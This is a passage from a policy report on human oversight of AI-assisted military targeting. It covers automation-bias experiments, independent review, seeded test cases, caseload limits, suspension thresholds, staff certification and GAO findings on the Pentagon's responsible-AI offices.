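The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than the group with the what-if question, although participants found the what-if question more helpful. But neither group differed significantly from the one with no questions, and asking both questions didn't help. In one statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants, the assumptions group came last for accuracy. A force should therefore test the wording of its questions on its own staff.

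Other experiments are more encouraging. *First Impressions* (2026) cites one on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection made people rely less on wrong advice and decide more accurately. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warning people in a medical setting about an AI system's errors reduced the system's influence on their mistakes. A targeting screen could carry a similar warning, such as "This system does not check the age of building records."

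Holding back part of an explanation to make people think seems less promising. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with route-finding and proofreading tasks. People followed wrong suggestions less often with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. An explanation is also more useful if the reviewer can check it. For example, an outline around a possible playground shows her where to look, which a confidence score of 94 percent does not.

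At 30 seconds per file, answering the question for 340 files takes less than three hours of staff time. A reviewer could evade it by pasting the same answer into every file. In the experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted, which showed whether they had read it. A reviewer could similarly mark the part of the image that shows what the building is used for, which is harder to fake than a written answer.

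### A judgement recorded before the machine's

The reviewer can also record her own judgment before the screen shows the software's recommendation. She gets the location and a recent image, without the database classification, and records what the building appears to be: a barracks, a school, or "can't tell". She may change her mind after seeing the recommendation, but the record keeps both answers.

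In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the advice.

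| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost because of the bad advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait.

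The forcing designs made almost no difference to overall accuracy when questions with right and wrong advice were counted together. Participants chose the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with these designs, 56 percent with AI but without them, and 42 percent with no AI. This implies that participants using these designs also followed good advice slightly less often. A military might accept that when the targets are buildings, where wrongly approving a strike usually does more harm than delaying one, but not when they are incoming missiles.

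People liked and trusted the designs less when the designs protected them better from bad advice. A force that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction may therefore choose one that protects its staff less. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy mental effort, and exhausted staff may be less willing to make that effort.

Even with the cognitive forcing designs, people followed the AI in nearly half of the cases where it was wrong. These designs are therefore worth trying but too weak to rely on alone.

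Recording the reviewer's first judgement is useful even if it doesn't improve the decision, because comparing it with her final judgement shows how much she relied on the software. Suppose she disagrees with the software at first on 40 files, then adopts its answer on 38 of them. Either the software has very good evidence or her review adds little, and an inspector can read those 38 files to find out which.

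The method has a weakness in targeting because the reviewer knows that somebody has proposed every building in her queue as a target. Mixing in buildings that nobody has proposed would make her first answer more honest. If these make up one file in five, the workload rises by a quarter. She can also evade the method by always answering "can't tell" and waiting for the machine's answer, so the force should count those responses and compare them between reviewers who see similar images.

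### Evidence and reviewers that are independent

Three reviewers who each miss 1 error in 10 will together miss only 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their mistakes are unrelated. But if all three rely on the same outdated record, they will all miss the error, however careful they are. For the same reason, checking the journalist's number against the same phone's contact list wouldn't have prevented the Signal leak.

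Real errors have a mix of causes. In a simple example, half of the wrong targets come from stale records in a shared database, half come from unrelated slips, and one objection is enough to stop a target. Three reviewers who all use that database will let through about 50 percent of the wrong targets, nearly all of them from stale records. Adding a fourth reviewer who uses it changes almost nothing. If one of the original three instead uses an outside source that exposes nine in ten stale records, only about 5 percent of the wrong targets get through.

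A source counts as outside only if its information didn't come from the target database. A public map, a local business listing, fresh surveillance or a person who knows the town may qualify. A second military database doesn't qualify if its entry was copied from the target database. Checking a map and a listing might take two or three minutes, but new surveillance can take days and compete with other missions.

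Reviewers can evade this rule by ticking a box marked "outside source checked" without checking one. Requiring a saved copy of the source with its date makes that harder. The form also needs a "nothing found" option. That answer should not count as confirmation, because a building missing from every map may still have people in it.

A second reviewer adds the most if she works separately. She shouldn't see the first reviewer's answer, and she should see the software's only after she has recorded her own. If the two reviewers disagree, the file goes to a third person, who sees both sets of reasons. It also makes sense for the two reviewers to start from different sources.

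*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that suggests why separation matters. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestions were correct, very experienced readers rated 82 percent of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, that fell to 46 percent, and inexperienced readers rated only 20 percent correctly.

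If two very experienced readers saw the same wrong suggestion and their remaining mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about 30 percent of the time. The figure could be higher, because the suggestion pushes both towards the same mistake. The system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions on 12 of the last 40 images, so the percentages may not apply to a working hospital, let alone a military headquarters. There seems to be no published trial of separate second review in AI-supported targeting.

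A second reviewer doubles the staff time for each target. Software can hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, but officers at neighbouring desks can still talk to each other, so it helps to assign the second review to another shift or building. Perfect agreement over hundreds of difficult files would be a reason to check whether the two reviewers work independently.

### Minimum times and maximum caseloads

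All of these measures take time. If 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts have to clear 1,000 targets in a day, their combined 240 hours allow 14.4 minutes per target, or 7.2 minutes per reviewer if two people check each one. Meals, briefings and handovers take up part of each shift, so eight hours of review is more realistic.

| Time actually spent reviewing | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
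|---|---|---|
| 12 hours each | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes each |
| 8 hours each | 9.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes each |

Five minutes may be enough to open an image, check a map and write an answer, but it leaves no time to follow up anything that looks odd.

A minimum review time keeps the approval button locked for, say, three minutes, which prevents two-second approvals. A 30-second wait was one of the designs that helped in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. But a reviewer can spend the wait on something else, and staff may come to treat the minimum as the expected time.

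A maximum caseload is more useful because it limits the queue. If a proper check takes ten minutes and a reviewer spends eight hours a day on checks, the limit is 48 files a day. With two reviewers per target, 20 people can clear 480 targets a day. That is more than the daily average of 340 in the Iran campaign but less than half of the first day's total. Clearing 1,000 would take 42 reviewers, which is a real demand on staff but a small one compared with the more than 2,000 people in the targeting cell from the Iraq war.

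The European Union lets airport security screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more items after ten minutes. Reading a target file is more varied than screening bags, so a headquarters could probably allow longer stints. It should still rotate reviewers through other work and measure whether they miss more errors late in a shift.

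Commanders can get around a caseload limit by counting a compound of 12 buildings as one target, or by adding untrained clerks to the review team. The limit should therefore be set as a number of buildings per qualified reviewer. If the queue exceeds the limit, the extra targets have to wait or the commander has to find more qualified reviewers.

### Refusing without a penalty

Refusing a target should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. On a targeting screen, approval and refusal should each take one click and one logged reason.

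The reviewer also needs to know what will happen after she refuses a file. A sensible rule is to return the file to the staff who built it, who can resubmit it only with new evidence and her reason attached. If the commander still wants to strike, he can overrule her in his own name. He keeps the final decision but cannot claim that the review cleared the target.

Rewards for accuracy may help too. Shimabukuro (2026), an AI-assisted commentary, describes an experiment in which people overrode 42 percent of faulty AI answers when given financial incentives, compared with 20 percent without them. The commentary is a weak, second-hand source, but the result is plausible. People with the incentive still accepted more than half of the faulty answers, so motivated reviewers also need evidence and time.

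Under this arrangement, reviewers will refuse some good targets, and a timid officer may refuse too many. The commander can deal with that by looking at the officer's reasons and her results on seeded test cases, but he should not set a quota for approvals.

Penalties for refusing targets are easy to hide, because a general can praise the safeguard in public and quietly move the officer who refuses most often to a worse job. Someone outside the unit should compare the ratings and postings of reviewers who refuse many targets with those of reviewers who refuse few. This comparison won't detect informal disapproval, such as a raised eyebrow in a briefing, which may be enough to discourage a junior officer from refusing.

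### Seeded cases

For years, airports have tested screeners during ordinary work with a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. It also records the tests the screener misses.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport, mainly to learn whether the scores predict how well screeners find real items. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 percent of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing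 a covert test.

The scores overstated performance, though, because screeners found a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items. A headquarters should similarly expect its reviewers to catch fewer errors in war than in an exercise.

Staff build a seeded case by introducing one known error into an ordinary file. They might restore an old classification for a building that is now a clinic, move the coordinates by one street, or give the wrong date for the evidence in the summary. The errors should resemble past failures, and each file should contain enough evidence for a careful reviewer to find the error.

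These cases belong in exercises that use the normal screens, staff numbers and pace. Planting them in live work, as airports do, would be reckless because a missed one could lead to a real strike.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 errors seeded in an exercise, their measured catch rate is 80 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 67 to 89 percent. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 targets in a real operation were wrong, reviewers would miss between two and seven of them, and perhaps more, since they do better in exercises than in operations. A force that wants to be reasonably sure of a catch rate above 75 percent needs at least 44 catches out of 50. If reviewers catch 160 of 200, the measured rate is still 80 percent, but the plausible range narrows to about 74 to 85 percent.

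These figures describe the team, not individual reviewers, because 50 cases spread over 20 reviewers is only two or three each. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison of individuals, as long as the tests were reasonably hard. For decisions with consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend a higher standard of reliability, which took 214 tests on average, while an even stricter standard took 481. Missing two seeded cases out of three is therefore too little evidence for a commander to punish an officer.

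The share of seeded files also affects how many errors reviewers catch, because people find rare things less often. If every second file were wrong, reviewers would be far more suspicious than they are on a normal day. The airport inserted its images into about 3 percent of bags. At that rate, 50 seeded cases require about 1,670 files. At ten minutes a file, that is roughly 14 hours for each of 20 reviewers, which is feasible a few times a year.

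A reviewer who refuses everything catches every seeded error, so the exercise must also measure how many good target files she refuses. The airport data couldn't show this, but the organisers can measure it by including 50 target files that they have verified thoroughly. A reviewer who catches 40 bad files and refuses 5 good ones is probably more useful than one who catches 45 and refuses 30.

Seeded cases also help show whether a low rejection rate comes from clean files or inattentive reviewers. Suppose a headquarters rejects 10 of 1,000 files, all correctly. If its reviewers catch 80 percent of seeded cases, about 12 or 13 files were probably wrong and the reviewers missed two or three. If they catch 20 percent, about 50 files were probably wrong and they missed 40. The estimate is rough because it assumes that real errors are about as hard to find as seeded ones.

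Planting easy errors is the easiest way to corrupt the measure. Reviewers may also warn each other or recognise old cases. At the airport, the average score rose over four years even though the operator replaced at least 10 percent of the images every year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing easy images when the average approaches 90 percent. A team from outside the headquarters should write the targeting cases and retire each one after use.

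### A threshold for suspension

A poor result has to have consequences. The context and risk criteria that CSET recommends for authorising a system can also help a force decide when to end that authorisation. There seems to be no tested threshold for this in targeting, so the force has to set its own.

For example, a headquarters that aims for a catch rate of 80 percent could run 50 seeded cases a month and suspend AI nominations of buildings if reviewers catch fewer than 33. This test would wrongly fail a team that catches 80 percent in fewer than 1 month in 100. It would detect a fall to 50 percent in about 98 months in 100, but it would miss a fall to 60 percent in roughly one month in four. A confirmed strike on a wrongly identified building should also trigger a suspension, whatever the latest score.

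The suspension should cover only the use that failed. The headquarters can keep using the software for trucks in open country while analysts compile the files on buildings by hand. The headquarters should restart the suspended use only after it has found the cause and reviewers have passed a fresh set of cases.

This leaves the commander with fewer targets, possibly in the middle of a campaign, so she will be tempted to postpone the test in a busy month, when it matters most. A missed test should therefore count as a failed one. She may also try to lower the threshold after a bad result. Setting it before the campaign makes it harder to change quietly, though a determined commander can still order the change.

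### When the enemy will not wait

The most serious objection to these steps is that an enemy who skips them will strike first. A launcher might fire while the reviewers are still discussing it. The objection holds for some decisions, and a force that applied the full review to all of them would lose soldiers and perhaps battles.

Annett suggests matching the form of human control to the decision. A person would approve each action when the decision commits a force to a course that is hard to reverse, and would supervise with the power to intervene when the machine has to act too quickly for each action to be approved. She wants control to shift between these arrangements as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. That flexibility is useful, but a hurried staff could use it to move every decision to supervision alone. The force should therefore decide in advance which decisions require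 approval and which require only supervision.

The case for speed is clearest in immediate defence, because when a missile is 40 seconds from a ship, nobody has time to check other sources. People can make proper decisions earlier, when they choose where the system may fire, at what kinds of object and under which conditions. Those settings should get the full review, with separate reviewers and seeded cases, because one wrong setting can affect every later engagement.

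When a mobile launcher is in the open, there are a few minutes for review. In that time, one reviewer can look at a live image, answer one question and check for civilians nearby. She hardly needs the target database, so having a second person read the same records would add little.

A force chooses when its planned strikes happen, so it can review the 1,000 targets of an opening day in advance. If 20 reviewers start ten days earlier, they have 100 targets a day. With eight hours of work each and two reviewers per target, each reviewer can spend 48 minutes on a file. If one reviewer then spends two minutes checking a fresh image of each target on the last day, that adds less than two hours of work per reviewer. Reviewing this way gives the enemy no extra time unless the war starts without warning.

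Some fixed buildings become urgent, for instance when a crew starts firing rockets from an unlisted warehouse. The commander can then use the faster route, but she should have to record what changed and when. Being on a list for the first day of a campaign does not count as a change. Inspectors can track the share of building strikes that staff label as urgent. If that share rises from 5 to 40 percent in a week, they should read the recorded reasons, since staff may be using the label to avoid the queue.

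## Training and staffing

Before a force uses a system, it should write down what each person must be able to do and test whether they can do it, using realistic files. Limiting the number of buildings per qualified reviewer achieves little if reviewers can qualify just by attending a briefing.

| Role | Must be able to | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Recognise the system's known types of failure | Sort 20 outputs into sound and faulty |
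| Commander | Ask what a recommendation rests on and when somebody last checked it | Question a briefing based on an expired entry |
| Legal adviser | Trace a legal judgement back to its evidence | Find the facts in a file that have only one source |
| Data owner | Settle challenges to an entry by the deadline | Rule on ten challenges, two of them mistaken |
| Tester | Explain which conditions a test left out | Turn raw results into written limits on use |

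Operators need to know the specific errors a system can make. In the 9 June example, the officer would have had a reason to open the entry if she had known that the language model sometimes puts an image's date on an older record. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes wouldn't have helped her much.

Commanders don't need to know how a neural network works, but they shouldn't approve a target until somebody has answered their questions. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of CSET says that service members must recognise when delegating a decision to a machine may be inappropriate.

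A legal adviser who checks only the estimate of civilian deaths can miss an error in the entry it is based on. If the entry wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the estimate may assume that no civilians are inside.

By October 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI. Kahn and colleagues note that it urges states to train the people who approve the use of military AI as well as those who operate it. Its training clause doesn't specify a syllabus or an exam.

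### Literacy and certification

General AI literacy covers lessons that apply to most systems, such as why a search for rare targets produces many false alarms. A course can teach these basics in a few days, and the knowledge stays useful for years. Certification should show that a person can use one version of one system for one purpose. CSET recommends exams for operators in lethal operations but doesn't tie the exams to a particular version of a system.

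An operator's certification should lapse when the system changes materially. Suppose operators qualified on a version whose summaries showed each record's date separately, and the next version merges the dates. The experienced operators are arguably worse off than newcomers, because they have learned to trust a date that may be wrong.

It is reasonable for an operator's certification to lapse if the regression test finds a type of error that the course didn't cover, or if a known error becomes much more common. It should also lapse after a move to a new theatre or a major change to the data feeds or how warnings are displayed. A minor software patch shouldn't cancel certification by itself, because the headquarters would soon run out of certified operators. The testers should decide whether certification lapses, because a commander short of staff will be tempted to call every change minor.

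Recertification can be quick. Operators could spend half a day on the differences between versions and then take a short exam with seeded cases from the new one. The old version should stay in use until enough people have passed. Certificates should also expire after a year, even if the system has not changed, because people forget their training.

### What West Point teaches

No armed force seems to have published a certification scheme of this kind. The programme best described in public sources is West Point's general AI education, which Kahn and colleagues outline alongside their experiment on automation bias.

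All cadets, including those who study English or political science, learn the fundamentals of AI and some of its applications. The programme progresses from basic concepts to applied work, and cadets practise using AI tools to learn and solve problems. The academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine", which covered leadership on battlefields with autonomous systems. Cadets have also used experimental AI in large-scale combat scenarios. They all go through basic military training and take courses such as "Introduction to Warfighting".

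The academy wants cadets to have justified confidence, meaning that the accuracy they expect from a system matches its real accuracy. This is a sensible aim, but a graduate who joins a targeting staff five years later still won't know the faults of the particular system she uses there. Some of the cadets' general knowledge of AI is also fairly weak. Only 33 of the 236 cadets in the experiment answered both of its questions about AI correctly, although the questions were hard and only 25 of about 9,000 members of the public got both right.

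### Does training reduce over-reliance?

In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it most, and the pattern was the same for familiarity alone. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured familiarity by whether people had heard about AI from friends, family, the news or other sources. The least familiar had a 19 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 29 percent for the moderately familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. For factual knowledge of AI, the corresponding figures were 22, 25 and 16 percent.

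The advice was right or wrong at random, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. The survey also compared different people rather than testing the same people before and after a course. It therefore can't show that a one-hour awareness briefing would make a sceptical sergeant too trusting, but its results are a reason to test for that.

When Kahn and colleagues adjusted the West Point results for several differences between the groups, cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, but a person's AI background made no significant difference. Military training, motivation or the academy's selection of students could explain the gap. But Kahn and colleagues tested for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so they could have missed the kind of curve Horowitz and Kahn found.

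Experience in the underlying job may help more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their real work. When studies with similar participants and tasks did find automation bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Several of the other studies used online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

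The mammogram experiment is an important exception, because its radiologists followed wrong suggestions even on a familiar task. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 25 percent of images correctly, hardly better than the inexperienced and far worse than the very experienced. The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. A course that shows only the software's successes could have the same effect, so trainees should see wrong outputs from the start.

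Training on a particular system's faults has less direct evidence behind it, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models may help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI-literacy training. Nobody seems to have published a study of a targeting staff before and after a course, so a force should test its own staff on seeded cases before and after training, and change the course if the catch rate doesn't improve.

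### Practising without the system

Reviewers need to keep doing the job if experience in it is what protects them. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns that software may improve the joint performance of people and AI while weakening people's ability to work alone. Good results with Maven therefore don't show how well a headquarters would manage without it.

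The simplest exercise is to switch the software off for one day a month. Staff build and check files by hand, and the organisers count the files completed and the planted errors caught. If staff complete 18 files in January but only 11 of similar difficulty in June, either they are losing skill or the headquarters has lost skilled people. The commander can also use the count to estimate how much work would continue if the system had to be halted. Some of these exercises should start without warning in the middle of a shift.

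In a different exercise, the organisers leave the system on but give it wrong data. They might freeze an image feed so every picture is two days old, shift all coordinates by 50 metres, or load a model that labels buses as troop carriers. They measure how long the staff take to notice and whether anyone reports the fault. This exercise is harder than working without the software because the screen looks normal. It needs a closed copy of the network so that no false entry reaches the authoritative database.

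Software may continue to influence its users for a while after it is switched off. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* cites experiments in which people kept reproducing an AI system's biases when they later worked alone. If a system regularly misses clinics inside barracks, its users may learn to overlook them too. Organisers should therefore score hand-built files against separately verified facts, not against the system's usual output.

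### Learning through GenAI.mil

Personnel have taken up AI tools much faster than courses could have trained them. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, about 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025, and 1.5 million, or roughly 43 percent of the workforce, were using them in June 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Teaching that many people in classes of 30 would take 50,000 classes.

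For everyday work, there is a strong case for learning by using the tools. Users try them on subjects they already know, so they can recognise some wrong answers, and they discover quirks that instructors did not mention. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that weather affected an algorithm, which they might never have learned in a classroom.

But people learn only from mistakes they find out about. Michael said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Another official said that a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI tool, for such a report and called the result its best in five years. Rogelberg points out that nobody has established whether the work is any good. If one figure in 50 is wrong and nobody checks the figures against their sources, a daily user may end the year more confident but no better at finding errors.

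Staff could fix this by spending ten of the 195 hours saved on tracing every figure in the draft. They would still save 185 hours and would learn where the tool goes wrong. With that feedback, wide use probably teaches basic literacy better than a slide presentation does.

Experience with GenAI.mil is poor preparation for target nominations, where feedback is scarce and comes too late. Using it to draft reports also teaches people little about how a launcher detector fails in snow. This experience could reasonably shorten the literacy course, but it shouldn't count towards certification on a targeting system.

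### The workforce the Pentagon hasn't counted

Planning this training requires knowing who needs it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the US Department of Defense could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had described AI work roles (sets of tasks and the knowledge they require) and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientists. But it had not assigned responsibility or set a timeline for the remaining steps, which included marking the roles in personnel databases and developing a qualification programme.

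GAO recommended that the Pentagon assign the responsibility, set the timeline, and make its personnel plan consistent with its other strategies. The Pentagon partly agreed. In August 2024, it promised to mark the work roles by September 2026 and complete the actions on responsibility by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. By September 2025, it had sent GAO no further information. GAO considered the recommendation on consistency partly addressed, because the plans still used inconsistent terms such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce".

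In its October 2026 report on responsible AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO asked Congress to consider directing the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* confirms that the recommendation to assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying the AI workforce was still open. The Pentagon had a better count of its AI projects than of the people working on them, having reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

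Officials on AI projects told GAO that better access to expertise would help them use AI responsibly, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps manage AI education had filled only three of its ten posts. Even a complete count of specialists could leave out most of Maven's users, because targeting officers are not computer scientists.

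### A staffing estimate for one headquarters

A headquarters can estimate how many reviewers it needs without waiting for the Pentagon's count. For example, it might handle 200 proposed targets a day, of which 120 are buildings and 80 are vehicles in the open. If two people spend ten minutes each checking every building and one person spends three minutes checking every vehicle, the work takes 44 hours a day. That requires six reviewers working up to eight hours each.

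Each of two daily shifts also has two operators and a legal adviser. Two data staff and one tester work each day. People work five days in seven and miss 20 percent of those working days for leave, illness and training, so filling one post every day takes 1.75 people.

| Role | On duty each day | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 4 | 7 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 11 |
| Legal advisers | 2 | 4 |
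| Data staff | 2 | 4 |
| Testers | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 28 |

The number of staff needed depends mainly on the review workload. If each building check takes 15 minutes instead of 10, the headquarters needs 31 people. If the number of targets doubles, it needs 37.

Training takes up a large part of the 20 percent of working time set aside for leave, illness and training. That is 52 of 260 working days a year for each person, and 22 remain after 25 days of leave and five of illness. Monthly practice without the system takes 12 of those days and a certification course takes five, which leaves five for recertifying on new versions. Half a day of recertification each quarter takes two days a year and fits easily, but half a day each month takes six, one more than is available. This is another reason not to update a targeting model every month. If people stay for three years, about nine newcomers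 a year will also need to certify before they review real targets.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that Pentagon strategy documents describe AI as a support for personnel, not a replacement. The estimate shows how hard that is in practice. The ten operators and reviewers on duty have 80 working hours a day between them. If the software fails, they could build 20 files a day by hand at four hours each, a tenth of the usual number, and would have no time to check them. A commander who needs more than 20 files a day has to keep additional analysts, even if they seem unnecessary while the software works.

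## Offices and rules that can delay or stop a system

A headquarters whose staff can build only a tenth of its target files by hand will be reluctant to switch off its software, and its commander may be the most reluctant of all. Someone other than the commander therefore needs the power to stop the software, at least temporarily. How well this works depends on who appoints that person, how much they can stop, and who can overrule them.

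### Six offices and what each can stop

One workable division of powers looks like this:

| Office | Who appoints it | What it can halt | Who may overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI officer in the unit | A technical authority outside the unit | One use of a system, for 72 hours | The commander, in a signed order that names the fault |
| Civilian harm mitigation team | The regional command, with a minimum size set by law | One target | The commander, with the team's objection attached |
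| Legal adviser | The service's legal branch | Nothing directly, but every target needs her written advice | The commander, with her advice attached |
| Incident reporting office | The defence ministry | One software version, in every unit | The minister, in writing |
| Inspector | The head of government, with the legislature's consent | Nothing, but commanders must answer the findings | Nobody may change the findings |
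| Legislature | The voters | Any use, by law or by withholding money | The courts, or a veto where one exists |

The responsible AI officer that CSET proposes would report mishaps to a higher authority. The officer also needs the power to suspend a use immediately, because reporting is too slow when a fault affects a target list due within hours. If the commander writes the officer's annual appraisal, the officer has the same reason to keep quiet as a reviewer who is afraid to refuse a target.

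Suppose the staff in the 9 June example discover the next morning that the new language model puts image dates on old records. The responsible AI officer switches off its summaries for buildings but leaves them on for vehicles. By noon, the commander wants the building summaries back because 60 entries are waiting to be reviewed. He can restore them by signing an order that describes the fault and includes an expiry date, and the inspector gets a copy the same day. Many commanders would rather have analysts open the 60 entries, which takes ten hours of staff time at ten minutes each.

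The commander should keep the final word, because the officer may be wrong and the commander answers for the soldiers who may die if nobody finds a launcher. The 72-hour limit protects him from an officer who is too cautious, since the suspended use resumes if the technical authority doesn't confirm the fault in that time.

Lawyers can also examine the software itself. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare it adopts. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets falls under this rule. A force can avoid the argument by giving such software the same legal review as a weapon.

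An incident reporting office is useful because one headquarters sees too few cases to recognise a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects 1 building file in 500, and ten headquarters each handle 100 such files a month. Each headquarters meets the fault about once every five months and will probably treat it as a one-off mistake. Together, they meet it about twice a month. Even if staff notice and report only half of the cases, the office will have about six similar reports after six months. It should also collect near misses, where somebody caught the error in time, because people have less to fear from reporting them.

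Inspectors' influence depends on what happens to their recommendations. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), from the Pentagon's internal watchdog, counts a recommendation as "resolved" once managers agree to it or propose a remedy, and as "closed" only after the inspectors have verified the work. A department can therefore accurately report every recommendation as resolved before carrying out any of them.

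A legislature acts slowly, but it can change the law and withhold money. It needs information to use those powers well, and in the United States the executive holds most of it. In November 2026, President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to work with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If a supplier holds a system's logs, a committee that asks for them may now have to deal with the White House as well. Congress would depend less on individual requests if a law required regular figures, such as the number of halts and overruled objections each quarter.

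### GAO's review of responsible AI at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has a Responsible AI Division, which assesses AI systems and advises the rest of the department. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles in 2020, and a May 2021 memo set six priorities for applying them. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and AI Office provides guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies carry out the work and find their own staff for it. GAO published a review of the division's work on 14 October 2026.

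Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts (45 percent) were still incomplete by April 2026, when the plan was nearly four years old. This count doesn't show how important the unfinished efforts are.

A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the full review. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. In August 2025, the Pentagon had made the Chief Digital and AI Office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary, which put another layer between the office and the department's leaders.

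The Responsible AI Working Council, where the Pentagon's components (its services, agencies and commands) are supposed to sort out shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings. Officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. For example, the Air Force had trouble getting information about other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure.

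The council is meeting again but has no charter defining its duties or how often it must meet. GAO warns that it could lapse again. A charter would make that less likely, but the council can't stop a system unless somebody gives it that power.

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI project each. The components were five armed services, the cyber and special operations commands, and three agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

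| Answer | Components, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Guidance sets up an oversight body, or the component has started on this | 9 |
| Guidance sets out oversight activities, or the component has started on this | 7 |
| The team has identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Shared tools and practices would help to apply the tenets | 6 |
| The project's requirements are not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
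| The respondent doesn't know whether monitoring will continue after deployment | 3 |

The nine oversight bodies are a good sign, but a body set out in guidance may never have stopped anything. The three answers about monitoring are more worrying, because drift begins after deployment and someone has to look for it. However, GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that some of the projects were at an early stage. Their teams may therefore still have time to arrange monitoring.

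In written responses, the Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, where staff presumably do most of their targeting work, and the Air Force said that suppliers weren't transparent about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. GAO didn't choose the ten projects to be representative, so the survey doesn't show how common these gaps are among the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI.

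GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email. By 22 October it had carried out neither, which is unsurprising after eight days, but it didn't answer when NPR asked about its schedule. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO hopes Congress will enforce older recommendations, including one to spell out which organisations handle which duties when they collaborate on AI. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, raised the same problem at a hearing in May 2025, saying that the department often lacks clarity about who is responsible for what.

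### How the civilian harm teams grew and shrank

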